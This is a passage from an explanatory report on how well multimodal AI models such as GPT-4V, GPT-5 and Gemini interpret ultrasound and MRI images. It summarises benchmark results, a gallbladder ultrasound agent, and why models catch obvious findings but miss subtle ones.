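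GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, however, was more even across abnormal and normal images than GPT-4V's. It was fully correct on 21 of the 58 abnormal images (36%, against 17% for GPT-4V) and on 12 of the 34 normal ones (35%, against 3%). It still reported a disease that wasn't there on 19 normal images. The two studies used different images and grading rules, so the gain is approximate. It may also be overstated, because textbook images are clearer than emergency-room ones and may have been in the model's training data. None of the tests in this section covered the GPT-6 family, which OpenAI has since released.

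Larger benchmarks test skills separately. U2-BENCH, Noble and colleagues' collection of 7,241 ultrasound cases, includes five tasks in which the model chooses from a fixed set of answers. The table shows accuracy on these tasks. To locate something, models chose one of nine positions in the image, because many could not reliably give coordinates.

| Task | Random guessing | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Dolphin-V1 |
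|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the disease | 41% | 49% | 54% | 43% | 68% |
| Recognise the view | 32% | 15% | 46% | 21% | 69% |
| Locate a lesion | 11% | 12% | 27% | 27% | 48% |
| Locate an organ | 7% | 9% | 18% | 27% | 60% |
| Locate a measuring point | 11% | 8% | 11% | 25% | 51% |

GPT-5 got 54% of the diagnoses right, a modest result given that guessing gets 41% because many questions have only two or three possible answers. It was the best general model overall, with a combined score of 0.325 out of 1, against 0.225 for GPT-4o. Dolphin-V1, a model specialised in ultrasound, scored 0.584. It shares its name with Dolphin AI, a company that employs several of the benchmark's creators, so an independent test would be useful.

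GPT-5 shows a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses on fetal scans. *Fetal-Gauge* (Alasmawi, Saeed and Yaqub, 2025) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about fetal ultrasound images, many of them taken from the plastic dummies on which sonographers train. GPT-5 came first with 55%, against 26% for guessing. It did fairly well at naming the anatomical plane (66%) and the structure inside a red box (58%), where guessing gets about a quarter right. It scored 23% on which way the fetus was lying, no better than chance, and 20% on whether the image showed a normal, benign or malignant condition, well below the 35% for guessing. Only 38 of the 21,468 test questions were answered correctly by all 15 models.

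*UltraG-Bench* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models base their correct answers on the right part of the image. It asks about visible facts, such as which organ lies in the upper centre of the image, and has the model outline the region that supports its answer. GPT-5.4 answered 36% of the questions correctly, but gave both a correct answer and an accurate enough outline in only 6%. An outline counted as accurate enough if the area it shared with the expert's was at least half of the area the two covered together. Claude 4.5 scored 33% and 2%. Part of the gap between the two scores may reflect the output format, since chat models are not built to draw precise outlines. Even so, the outlines would have given a doctor little help in checking the answers against the image.

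These scores can't be ranked against each other because they come from different patient groups and use different measures. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) decline to rank models for this reason in *Vision–Language Models in Ultrasound Imaging*, a review of 32 studies.

### Why ultrasound is hard for a general model

Researchers have offered several explanations, and have tested some of them much better than others.

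Ultrasound images have few landmarks. A chest X-ray always shows roughly the same scene, but a close-up of a kidney can look like several other things. Radiologists avoid this problem because the person holding the probe knows where it is. To test the effect, Fettahoğlu and colleagues repeated their questions, adding only a short code for the probe's position, such as "RUQ" for right upper quadrant. Fully correct answers rose from 48% to 83% on anatomy and from 59% to 88% on the view, but only from 36% to 49% on disease. With the code, the model still missed or mislabelled the disease in 26 of the 58 abnormal images and reported disease in 16 of the 34 normal ones. Similarly, when Noble and colleagues named the organ in the prompt for 521 breast and thyroid cases, Gemini 2.0 Pro's diagnostic accuracy rose from 45% to 52%. So not knowing where the image was taken explains most of the errors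 about anatomy and a smaller part of the errors about disease.

Some ultrasound signs are visible only in motion. In a healthy chest, the lung's surface slides against the chest wall with each breath, and the absence of this sliding can mean a collapsed lung. Lee, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues (2026), in *Morphology, Not Motion*, gave several models ten frames from each of 125 lung ultrasound clips. The models did best on signs visible in a single frame (bright vertical streaks called B-lines and areas of solid-looking lung) and were unreliable on sliding. Some improved when the researchers turned the clip into an M-mode image, which plots one line of the picture over time so that movement appears as a pattern, but their accuracy remained modest.

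*Comprehensive Echocardiography Interpretation Using Video and Multiview Vision-Language AI* offers supporting evidence from a different kind of system, a model that matches heart ultrasound scans with text. The model did substantially better with video and several views than with single images. Neither study explains GPT-4V's failures on the Israeli images, though, because the radiologists had chosen stills in which the finding was clear, and a swollen kidney can be recognised without video.

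**Unusual planes.** Models may misread ultrasound images because the probe can cut through the body at any angle. The results on views and fetal orientation above fit this explanation, since GPT-5 recognised the correct view in less than half of the U2-BENCH cases. These results don't show how many wrong diagnoses come from difficulty with planes, and the probe-code experiment suggests that fixing the view leaves most of the errors in place.

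Speckle, the grainy texture of ultrasound, could hide the faint differences on which a diagnosis depends, and resizing the image could make this worse. This is still conjecture for general chat models, because none of these studies compared a model's answers on the same images with more and less speckle.

General models learn from pictures with accompanying text, and the internet probably holds fewer captioned ultrasound images than X-rays. Noble and colleagues name this shortage as a likely cause of the weak results but did not test it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this explanation for GPT-4V, though there is good indirect evidence for it from what happens when developers supply the missing images.

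### What specialised training changes

Fine-tuning means continuing a trained model's training on examples of a particular task. Alasmawi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2, an open model with 11 billion parameters, on their own fetal images. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 85%, thirty points above GPT-5, and its accuracy on the fetus's orientation rose from 23% to over 80%. Diagnosis improved less. It peaked at 49% and fell to 35% with further training, which suggests the model had begun to memorise its examples. A second open model reached 59% on diagnosis. Some of the test images came from the same public collections as the training images, so the gains would probably be smaller at a new hospital.

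The largest effort of this kind is LUMI, described in *Towards Real-World Ultrasound Understanding*. Its developers fine-tuned a small open model, with 4 billion parameters, on nearly 1.5 million examinations from Chinese hospitals. They paired each examination's images, about 12 on average, with the doctor's report. LUMI wrote better reports than general, medical and ultrasound-specific models, and the developers credit the amount of data and the pairing of whole examinations with reports more than any clever design. That fits the shortage explanation well, but the comparison favours LUMI because its test reports came from the same source as its training reports.

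Specialised heart models also make measurements. The review *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* describes EchoCLIP, a model trained on more than a million heart videos with expert reports. At outside hospitals, its estimates of ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, were off by 7.1 percentage points on average.

Training on ultrasound helps more with some tasks than others. *UltraBench 2* (Radhachandran, Tupper and colleagues, 2026) found that image encoders trained on ultrasound still classified images best, but the best general-purpose encoders had caught up at outlining structures. A general model can also improve by using a specialist program. Zhu and colleagues connected InternVL3.5, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, to UltraSAM3, their own program for outlining structures in ultrasound images. The chat model selects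 what to outline, UltraSAM3 outlines it, and the chat model answers from the outline. Accuracy rose from 37% to 60%, and the share of answers that were both correct and properly outlined rose from 1% to 45%. When they replaced UltraSAM3 with SAM3, the general-purpose program on which they had modelled the approach, accuracy fell to 9%.

### The right upper quadrant agent

The most complete attempt to apply specialised training in hospitals is an agent that interprets ultrasound of the right upper quadrant, the usual first scan for suspected gallbladder disease. *Nature Communications* published the study in October 2026, but the details below come from the January preprint by Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound*.

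The researchers collected 9,189 examinations with 594,099 images from Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. They used a language model, Llama 3, to extract the findings mentioned in each free-text report, and kept the 18 findings that appeared in more than 5% of cases. They took 32 evenly spaced frames from each video, removed the text printed on the images, and shrank each frame to 224 × 224 pixels.

The agent then works in three stages:

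1. An encoder that its developers had trained on two million ultrasound images processes the 32 frames. A further component weighs the frames by importance, combines them, and gives a probability for each of the 18 findings.
2. Qwen2.5-VL, an open multimodal model with 7 billion parameters that the team fine-tuned on 8,269 of the Johns Hopkins cases, writes a report from the frames and those predictions.
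3. Llama 3 reads the report with the patient's details and diagnosis codes, and predicts whether the patient needs gallbladder surgery.

For the first stage, the researchers compared their system with an otherwise identical one whose encoder, ResNet-50, was trained on ordinary photographs. The system with the ultrasound encoder did better across the findings. Its average AUROC was 0.826 on 920 held-out Johns Hopkins cases. AUROC is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen patient with the finding higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.781 on 108 cases from Stanford and 0.667 on 257 cases from a hospital in Changsha, China. The team attributes this large drop to differences in patients, scanners and scanning habits.

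The agent's errors are the reverse of GPT-4V's. Its sensitivity was 78% and its specificity 89% for gallstones, and 64% and 94% for fatty liver. For cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder and a main reason for ordering the scan, specificity was 98% but sensitivity only 16%, so the agent missed about five cases in six. The low sensitivity comes partly from the cut-off at which the agent reports a finding. Its AUROC for cholecystitis was 0.776, so a lower cut-off would catch more cases but also cause more false alarms. GPT-4V had no cut-off to adjust, because it only named a disease.

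For report writing, the team compared three versions built on different open models, and the one based on Qwen was best. Its reports contained about 61% of the facts in the radiologists' own, according to an automated check. In a blinded test, radiologists picked out the unedited reports 85% of the time. After a person corrected the drafts, which took 68 seconds each on average, the radiologists were right 46% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The preprint's summary describes the reports as indistinguishable from those of experts, but this is true only of the edited ones.

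Using the agent's reports, the system predicted surgery less accurately than if it had predicted "no surgery" for everyone. The team tested it on 434 patients with confirmed cholecystitis. About 15% had the operation, so the system would have been right about 85% of the time by always predicting "no surgery". It was right in 72% of cases and identified 60% of the patients who had surgery. These figures imply roughly 40 correct recommendations to operate and nearly 100 wrong ones. With radiologists' reports instead, accuracy was 84% and the system identified 67% of the patients who had surgery.

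The preprint does not compare the agent with GPT-5 or any other general chatbot, so how much better it does on these patients is unknown. In *AI Tool Could Help Radiologists Interpret Ultrasounds Faster and More Accurately*, a University of Colorado news article by Carlson, senior author Harrison Bai says, "We're not trying to build an AI radiologist." Bai expects the agent to save time by drafting preliminary reports, but the team did not measure whether it does. At the current cut-off, the agent misses five in six inflamed gallbladders, so the radiologist would still have to read every scan in full.

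## How well do the models read MRI scans?

Multimodal models almost always recognise an MRI slice as MRI, and the better ones are good at spotting brain tumours. They do much worse on normal brains, small abnormalities, and diagnoses that depend on images they were not given. Their scores, including GPT-4V's, also vary widely with how researchers design the test.

### GPT-4V on unseen images

Strotzer, Nieberle and colleagues, in *Toward Foundation Models in Radiology?* (*Radiology*, November 2024), tested GPT-4V on 515 single images from 470 patients. They collected the replies in February and March 2024. The images were unseen data, so the model is unlikely to have remembered them from training. They were CT, MRI and X-ray images from neuroradiology, chest radiology and musculoskeletal radiology, and 345 showed an abnormality while 170 were normal.

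GPT-4V wrote a free-text report on each image and separately answered yes/no questions about whether an image showed a particular disease. Four board-certified radiologists and a first-year trainee from outside radiology also answered the yes/no questions.

GPT-4V named the type of scan correctly in all 515 images and the body region in 511. Its reports correctly identified a brain tumour in 45 of 50 MRI images, its best result for any disease. It did worst on collapsed lungs, recognising none of 33 on CT and X-ray.

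The 90% looks less impressive because GPT-4V also reported disease in 147 of the 170 normal images (86.5%). If a test had 50 images of brain tumours and 50 of normal brains, and GPT-4V reported disease in the normal brains at that overall rate, it would be right on about 45 of the tumours and 7 of the normal brains, or 52 of the 100 images.

The yes/no answers fit this estimate. *Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?*, a later comparison of GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini, gives GPT-4V's accuracy in the *Radiology* study as 60% for multiple sclerosis, 56% for brain tumours, 54% for brain haemorrhage and 46% for ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery. These are probably the yes/no scores, since the haemorrhage figure matches the published counts. GPT-4V said yes to all 25 images with a haemorrhage and to 23 of the 25 without one, so 27 of its 50 answers were correct. It also missed 11 of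 25 ischaemic strokes. The human readers' sensitivity and specificity were both 97.2% across all the yes/no tasks.

Identifying the type of tumour was harder than detecting one. *Evaluating Large Language Models in the Image-Based Diagnosis of Intracranial Tumors* compared 14 neurosurgeons with two models on the same 20 brain MRI images, which showed three kinds of tumour and some conditions that were not tumours. The surgeons averaged 84.6% correct, while GPT-4V got 6 images right (30%) and its successor GPT-4o got 14 (70%). The gap between the two models is large, although the test was small.

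### Why another test gave GPT-4V 76%

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions*, Sussan, Brawley and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4V 29 teaching cases from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in July 2024. Each case had a short patient history, CT or MRI images of the brain or nervous system, and four possible diagnoses. GPT-4V chose the correct diagnosis in 22 cases (76%).

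GPT-4V had done far worse on MRI images six to nine months earlier. Huppertz and colleagues' test in Aachen included 60 MRI images. When GPT-4V had only the image, its first diagnosis was right for 2 of them. The table compares these results.

| Test | What GPT-4V received | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huppertz and colleagues | One MRI image | First diagnosis | 2 of 60 (3%) |
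| Same images | Image, age, sex and main complaint | First diagnosis | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Same images | Image, age, sex and main complaint | First diagnosis or any listed alternative | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| Strotzer and colleagues | One MRI image of a brain tumour | Report identifies a tumour | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Sussan and colleagues | History, CT or MRI images, four options | Right option | 22 of 29 (76%) |

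In the Aachen rows, one team tested one model on one set of images, yet the model's score rose from 3% to 63% as it received more text and the marking became more lenient.

The design of the 29-case test favoured the model. Each question had four answer options, so guessing would score 25% on average. On Busch and colleagues' larger set of cases from the same RSNA collection, GPT-4V had scored 64% with answer options but 27% without them. All 29 cases also showed some disease, so GPT-4V's tendency to report disease in normal images could not lower its score.

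The difference could also be due to chance, because with 29 questions and one attempt at each, the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 88%, which includes the 64% from the larger set. Case difficulty probably matters too, since Sussan and colleagues cite another team's result of 31 out of 72 (43%) on RSNA's "Case of the Day" challenges. They also could not rule out that some of the cases had been in the training data, although only RSNA members can open the collection.

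The team did not run the test without images, so it is unclear how many of the 22 correct answers depended on them. They asked GPT-4V to estimate how much the image and the text had each contributed to its answer. The image's estimated share averaged 63% for correct answers and 77% for wrong ones, and it was 70% or more in all seven wrong answers. Sussan and colleagues suggest that a high image share could be a warning sign of a wrong answer. But these percentages are part of the model's reply and do not measure how it reached the answer. The pattern could also arise because some patient histories contain few clues, which would make those questions harder and lower the text's estimated share.

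Other evidence does point to image reading as the weak step. *Impact of Multimodal Prompt Elements on Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4(V)* (Schramm, Preis and colleagues, 2024) varied the information the model received about challenging brain MRI cases. A written description of the findings, which spares the model from reading the image, contributed most to its performance.

### Seven models on the same MRI images

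The Aachen department later ran a similar test on seven models, reported in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026). The test used 60 X-rays, 60 CT images and 60 MRI images from the hospital's archive. Two radiologists picked one image per patient that clearly showed the decisive abnormality (a few patients had no abnormality). Between December 2024 and March 2025, each model diagnosed every image twice, once from the image alone and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The table shows how many of the 60 MRI images each model got right.

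| Model | Image only | With clinical context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 11 (18%) | 17 (28%) |
| GPT-4o | 6 (10%) | 21 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4 (7%) | 13 (22%) |
| Perplexity AI | 4 (7%) | 9 (15%) |
| LLaVA | 3 (5%) | 5 (8%) |
| Google Vision AI | 2 (3%) | 12 (20%) |
| LLaVA-Med | 0 | 10 (17%) |
| All seven | 30 of 420 (7%) | 87 of 420 (21%) |

Gemini 2.0 did best when the models saw only the image. With one added sentence about the patient, GPT-4o got 15 more answers right and overtook it. LLaVA-Med, an open model adapted for medicine, recognised nothing without that sentence.

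The models did worst on MRI. Over both rounds they got 13.9% of MRI images right, against 17.3% of X-rays and 20.7% of CT images, though the gap between MRI and X-ray could be due to chance. Hallucinations were also most common on MRI, where in 78.3% of readings the model described a finding that was not there or mistook the type of scan or body part. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* suggests that MRI is harder because it shows more complex anatomy, comes in more varieties and is rarer in public image collections. These explanations are plausible, but the paper does not test them.

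The extra accuracy that came with context probably had little to do with better reading of the images. In their earlier study of GPT-4V, Huppertz and colleagues found 47 images, across all types of scan, that the model diagnosed correctly only when given context. They then replaced each with a normal image from the same kind of scan and kept the context unchanged. GPT-4V recognised only 4 of the 47 replacements as normal. For most of the rest, it evidently still diagnosed disease from the patient's age, sex and complaint.

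The seven models are also no longer new. von der Stück and colleagues cite a radiology board examination with many images on which two later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, scored 76% and 75%, above the human average of 72.9%. They doubt that such scores carry over to clinical images, but they could not test this with their data because neither model was among the seven.

### NeuroVLM-Bench

*NeuroVLM-Bench* (Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of newer models on brain images. It uses 29,538 single images from public collections, of which 18,418 are MRI slices and the rest CT. The models received no patient history and had to fill in a fixed form for each image, giving the diagnosis, its subtype, the type of scan, the MRI sequence, the plane of the slice and their confidence in the diagnosis.

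The team screened 20 models on 30% of the images, tested the stronger ones on another 45%, and compared the last nine on the remaining 25%. The team tested each of these nine twice, once with no examples and once with 20 worked examples in the prompt, four from each class.

The main measure is the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It equals twice the number of correct detections, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms. If a model finds 80 of 100 tumours and wrongly reports a tumour in 40 other images, its F1 is 160 / (160 + 20 + 40), or 0.73. The table gives F1 for three of the models, first without examples and then with them.

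| Class | Images in the collection | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Chat | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 12,149, all MRI | 0.88 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.91 → 0.94 |
| Stroke | 6,563, all CT | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 1,411, all MRI | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.46 → 0.53 | 0.62 → 0.55 |
| Other abnormalities | 257, all MRI | 0.08 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.22 | 0.08 → 0.19 |
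| Normal | 9,158, half MRI and half CT | 0.59 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.53 | 0.62 → 0.59 |

The models recognised tumours more reliably than any other class, probably because most tumours form a mass that contrasts with the surrounding brain. Nearly all the finalists identified the type of scan almost perfectly, but the models were much worse at naming the kind of tumour or stroke. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on these subtypes, with an F1 of 0.32 when given no examples.

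The stroke scores don't measure how well the models read MRI, because every stroke image is a CT slice. Strokes are often faint on CT in the first hours. In one of the stroke collections, the damaged areas were marked using diffusion MRI as the reference, which suggests that CT alone would not have been reliable enough.

Multiple sclerosis was harder because the patches are small and their number and position matter as much as their appearance. "Other abnormalities" included abscesses, cysts and other conditions that can look like tumours. Models did worst on this class, and mistaking an abscess for a tumour can be serious because an abscess needs antibiotics, whereas a tumour may need surgery. The class is small and mixed, so its scores are also the least precise.

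Even the good tumour scores need some caution, because the type of image is a clue to the diagnosis. All the CT images show either a stroke or a normal brain, and all the FLAIR images show either multiple sclerosis or a normal brain. Many tumour images are T1 slices taken after an injection of contrast agent, which makes many tumours bright. Of the 6,392 images labelled as this type, 6,344 show a tumour and none shows a normal brain. A model could therefore do well on these images by associating contrast with tumours, which it could have learned from ordinary medical writing, though nobody knows how much this helped.

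The collection also has far fewer patients than images. The 3,427 FLAIR images, for example, came from 131 people, and one tumour collection has 3,064 slices from 233 patients. Slices from the same patient resemble each other, so the narrow confidence intervals around the scores probably understate the uncertainty about new patients.

The 20 worked examples raised the average F1 over the five classes for eight of the nine finalists. MedGemma 1.5 4B, Google's small medical model, gained the most, rising from 0.42 to 0.56, about the same as GPT-5 Chat scored without examples. Qwen 2.5-VL, an open general-purpose model, fell from 0.36 to 0.21 and stopped detecting stroke and multiple sclerosis.

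The examples also made GPT-4o, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro worse at recognising normal brains. Sixteen of the 20 examples showed disease, while about 31% of the test images were normal, so the prompt may have biased the models towards disease. Adding the examples made GPT-4o's prompts about seven times longer and its cost per image about six times higher.

Each model gave a probability that its diagnosis was correct. The team sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. A model that gives 90% confidence on every image and is right on 70% of them has an error of 0.20.

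Without examples, the error was 0.14 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the lowest of the nine, 0.19 for GPT-5 Chat and 0.23 for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average F1, but its confidence was not the most trustworthy. Worked examples reduced the error for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.23 to 0.18 but raised it for GPT-5 Chat from 0.19 to 0.22. A doctor could not safely use these confidence scores to decide which answers to check. Huppertz and colleagues also found no significant relationship between GPT-4V's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, and its accuracy.

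GPT-5 Chat was the newest general model in the final round, so these scores describe general models more than a year old.

### What one slice leaves out

Nearly all of these tests used single images, while a real MRI examination has many slices in several sequences. In an invented example, a 45-year-old woman has had a weak left hand since yesterday. Her examination contains six sets of 30 slices, or 180 images. Two neighbouring FLAIR slices show a bright spot 8 millimetres wide, deep in the right half of the brain.

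The spot could be a stroke from yesterday, the scar of an old stroke she never noticed, or a patch of multiple sclerosis with active inflammation. All three can look the same on FLAIR. A radiologist would tell them apart using the other images, including the ADC map, which the scanner computes from the diffusion images to show how freely water moves.

| Images | Stroke from yesterday | Old stroke scar | Inflamed multiple sclerosis patch |
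|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | Bright | Bright | Bright |
| Diffusion | Bright | Usually not bright | Sometimes bright |
| ADC map | Dark | Bright | Usually bright |
| T1 after contrast | Usually unchanged | Unchanged | Usually brighter |

If the three diagnoses are equally likely before the scan, any reader, human or machine, has a one-in-three chance of picking the right one from the FLAIR slice alone. The ADC map would identify the fresh stroke, and the contrast images would distinguish the inflamed patch from the old scar. Other slices could show more patches beside the brain's fluid spaces, which would favour multiple sclerosis, and an older scan would show whether the spot is new.

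The choice of key image can therefore make a test impossible or easy. A fresh stroke may be the most conspicuous thing on a diffusion slice but not show up on a FLAIR slice, so a wrong diagnosis from the FLAIR slice alone is weak evidence about the model's ability to read images.

GPT-4V did better when researchers gave it matching images to compare. In *Can ChatGPT4-vision identify radiologic progression of multiple sclerosis on brain MRI?*, it had to say whether the disease had progressed between two MRI images of the same patient, which the researchers had aligned so that each spot in the brain lay in the same place in both. It was right for 85 of 100 pairs. Two conventional image-analysis programs that the team had trained on other patients from the same hospital were each right for 94. A person using ChatGPT would have to find and align the matching slices first.

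### Giving the models the whole scan

If missing slices are the problem, a model should do better when it receives all of them. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), 2026) tested this with ten models. Its benchmark, RadM-Bench, has 360 public teaching cases in English and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital.

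For the routine cases, the researchers gave each model the patient's history in four ways: alone, with key images that a radiologist had selected, with one in five slices of the full scan, and with every slice. They converted the full scans to video. The median case had 2 key images and 163 video frames.

Each model listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists, who did not know which model had written each list, graded the diagnoses from 0 to 3 for completeness. The team multiplied each grade by a weight that fell from 1.0 for first place to 0.2 for fifth, and kept the highest result. A complete diagnosis in second place therefore scored 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The table shows average scores on the routine cases for the four commercial models.

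| Model | History only | With key images | With one slice in five | With every slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning version) | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Key images improved the score of all ten models, but full scans helped less. All eight models that could process every slice scored lower with the whole scan than with the key images, by between 5% and 31%. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost the entire benefit of the images and scored the same as with the history alone. (The other two models ran out of memory or room for text and images, so the researchers tested them only on one slice in five.)

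Six of the eight models did no better with every slice than with one in five, even though a model that receives only one in five has a 40% chance of missing an abnormality that appears on three consecutive slices. Skipped slices therefore do not explain the drop. The researchers concluded that the models could not pick out the few slices that mattered, which a radiologist had already done for them when they were given key images.

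The full scans were compressed as video, while the key images were ordinary picture files, so lost detail may explain part of the drop. Giving GPT-4o every slice instead of the key images did not improve its total score, but raised its score in 110 of the 360 cases and lowered it in 129.

RadM-Bench pools CT and MRI, so the size of the drop on MRI alone is unknown. Of the 360 routine cases, 96 were purely MRI, 169 were purely CT and most of the others combined several types of scan. The drop may be larger on MRI, because the model has to search through slices and also compare sequences, which the researchers stored as separate videos.

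The commercial models did better on the teaching cases than on the routine ones. With key images, o3 averaged 1.14 on the teaching cases and 0.79 on the routine ones. Some of the teaching cases may have been in its training data, since they were on a public website, and the routine cases also contain more ambiguous findings. The Chinese text probably doesn't explain the gap. All ten models scored lower when the researchers translated the routine histories into English, most likely because the machine translation lost some information.

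## Why do the models catch gross findings and miss subtle ones?

The models miss subtle findings mainly because they misread images, and a model that misreads an image badly can still recognise its most obvious features. Several experiments support this. Researchers know much less about what causes the misreading, because they have tested only some of the proposed explanations.

The pattern appears on both ultrasound and MRI. In Brin and colleagues' test, GPT-4V recognised every ultrasound image as ultrasound but seldom identified the disease correctly. The models in NeuroVLM-Bench detected brain tumours far more reliably than the small patches of multiple sclerosis.

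### GPT-4V on 92 teaching cases

For *Can GPT-4V(ision) Serve Medical Applications?*, published in October 2023, researchers in Shanghai tested GPT-4V on 92 cases with 266 images from Radiopaedia, a website where radiologists publish teaching cases. The team chose only cases posted in 2023, so the cases were probably not in GPT-4V's training data.

GPT-4V usually recognised the type of scan and the body part. It also identified implanted devices and foreign objects, such as a coin in a patient's gullet on a chest X-ray. The researchers suggest that such objects are easier to recognise because they have more distinctive features than disease. GPT-4V seldom gave the right diagnosis, and often just listed diseases from general medical knowledge. The team did not calculate accuracy, and marked a statement as definitely wrong only if it contradicted Radiopaedia's description.

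Even when GPT-4V noticed a large abnormality, it could get the details wrong. On a brain MRI with a large tumour near the pituitary gland, it reported a mass but placed it in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Given a single MRI image of a meningioma, a tumour that is usually benign, it listed several possible diseases. Given four images, it wrongly settled on glioblastoma, an aggressive cancer. On a pelvic CT scan with a smaller abnormality, a cyst of 9 × 12 millimetres, it reported nothing abnormal.

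In another case, the researchers uploaded four pelvic MRI images of a woman with endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. They asked what the arrows on the images pointed to. The arrows marked a mushroom-shaped sign of the disease on the wall of the rectum. GPT-4V described all four as images of a knee and suggested torn cartilage. When the team told it that the images showed the pelvis, it answered that the arrows pointed to the womb and suggested a thickened lining, fibroids or adenomyosis, a related disease of the womb's muscle.

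The researchers counted the corrected reply as an accurate diagnosis, but it never mentions endometriosis or the rectum. Radiopaedia's description does include fibroids and possible adenomyosis, so the reply was partly right. But both conditions are common, and GPT-4V could have suggested them for almost any pelvic MRI of an adult woman.

### Measuring where a model places a finding

The Shanghai team also asked GPT-4V to draw boxes around organs and abnormalities on 16 images. They compared each box with the correct one using the overlap score (intersection over union), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0.

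Suppose a tumour fills a 100 × 100 pixel box, and a model draws a box of the same size 50 pixels too far to the right and 50 pixels too low. The boxes share 50 × 50 = 2,500 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 2,500 = 17,500, so the overlap score is 2,500 / 17,500, or about 0.14.

GPT-4V's mean score was 0.16, about what it would get if every box were the right size but shifted across and down by almost half its width and height. The team asked for each box at least four times and averaged the coordinates. Counting just the best attempt on each image raises the mean to only about 0.22.

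GPT-4V scored zero on a liver tumour, a kidney tumour, a breast mass and a broken bone in the hand. Its best score was 0.57, on a brain tumour. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the model scored only 0.14 on a whole liver and 0.12 or less on two kidneys.

GPT-4V apparently placed two structures where they usually appear, even after researchers had turned the images. On a spine MRI, it scored 0.36 for locating the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine. When the researchers turned the image upside down so that the sacrum was at the top, GPT-4V still drew its box near the bottom and scored zero. Its score for the cerebellum fell from 0.35 to 0.05 when they rotated a brain image. These were single images, so they don't show how common the problem is.

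### Asking about findings that are not there

*ProbMed*, a larger test, measures the gap between general recognition and identifying specific findings. Yan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Worse than Random?*, built it from 6,303 images, of which about half were chest X-rays, 1,014 were MRI and none were ultrasound. Most of its yes-or-no questions come in pairs, one about something the image shows, such as a particular finding, and one about something it doesn't show. A model gets credit for a type of question on an image only if it answers every question of that type about the image correctly.

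Under this scoring, a model can do worse than chance. Suppose there are 100 pairs of questions. A model that flips a coin for each question gets about 100 of the 200 questions right, and both answers right in about 25 pairs. A model that always says yes also gets 100 questions right, but no complete pairs. LLaVA-v1, an early open model, came close to this on brain MRI, where it answered 48% of individual questions about findings correctly but got the full set right for fewer than 1% of images.

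The table shows how often two OpenAI models got every question of each kind right.

| Question | Chance, as published | GPT-4V, all images | GPT-4o, all images | GPT-4V, brain MRI | GPT-4o, brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 25% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Organ | 25% | 72% | 69% | 94% | 97% |
| Normal or abnormal | 50% | 53% | 62% | 59% | 66% |
| Which finding | 36% | 35% | 29% | 36% | 26% |
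| Where it is | 36% | 22% | 24% | 28% | 30% |

Both models did well when the answer depended on the whole image and poorly when it depended on a small part of it. On brain MRI, GPT-4V almost always recognised the scan and the organ but identified the findings correctly in only about a third of the images.

The published chance levels for the last two rows look too high. Guessing gets a pair right 25% of the time, and less often when an image has several findings. Normal images have only one question about findings, which raises that row's chance level somewhat, but none about position. So GPT-4V probably did a little better than guessing on findings and about as well as guessing on position.

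Yan and colleagues examined GPT-4V's errors about findings on images where it had already answered the simpler questions correctly. In 52% of these errors it denied a finding that was present, and in 42% it accepted one that was absent. Accepting absent findings made up a larger share of errors for Google's Gemini Pro, at 60%.

The questions are not perfect. GPT-4 extracted many of the findings from image captions, which can leave out something the image shows. Two medically trained reviewers checked a sample of 1,090 questions with their answers and judged 98% of them correct.

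### Radiology's Last Exam

The models in ProbMed are old, and most of its images came from published papers that could have been in the models' training data. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, tested newer models on 50 difficult cases that they kept private. Radiologists from several institutions submitted the cases, and two specialists chose those with a single clear diagnosis. Each case was one image without patient history. There were 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. An exact diagnosis earned one point, and a partly correct diagnosis earned half a point.

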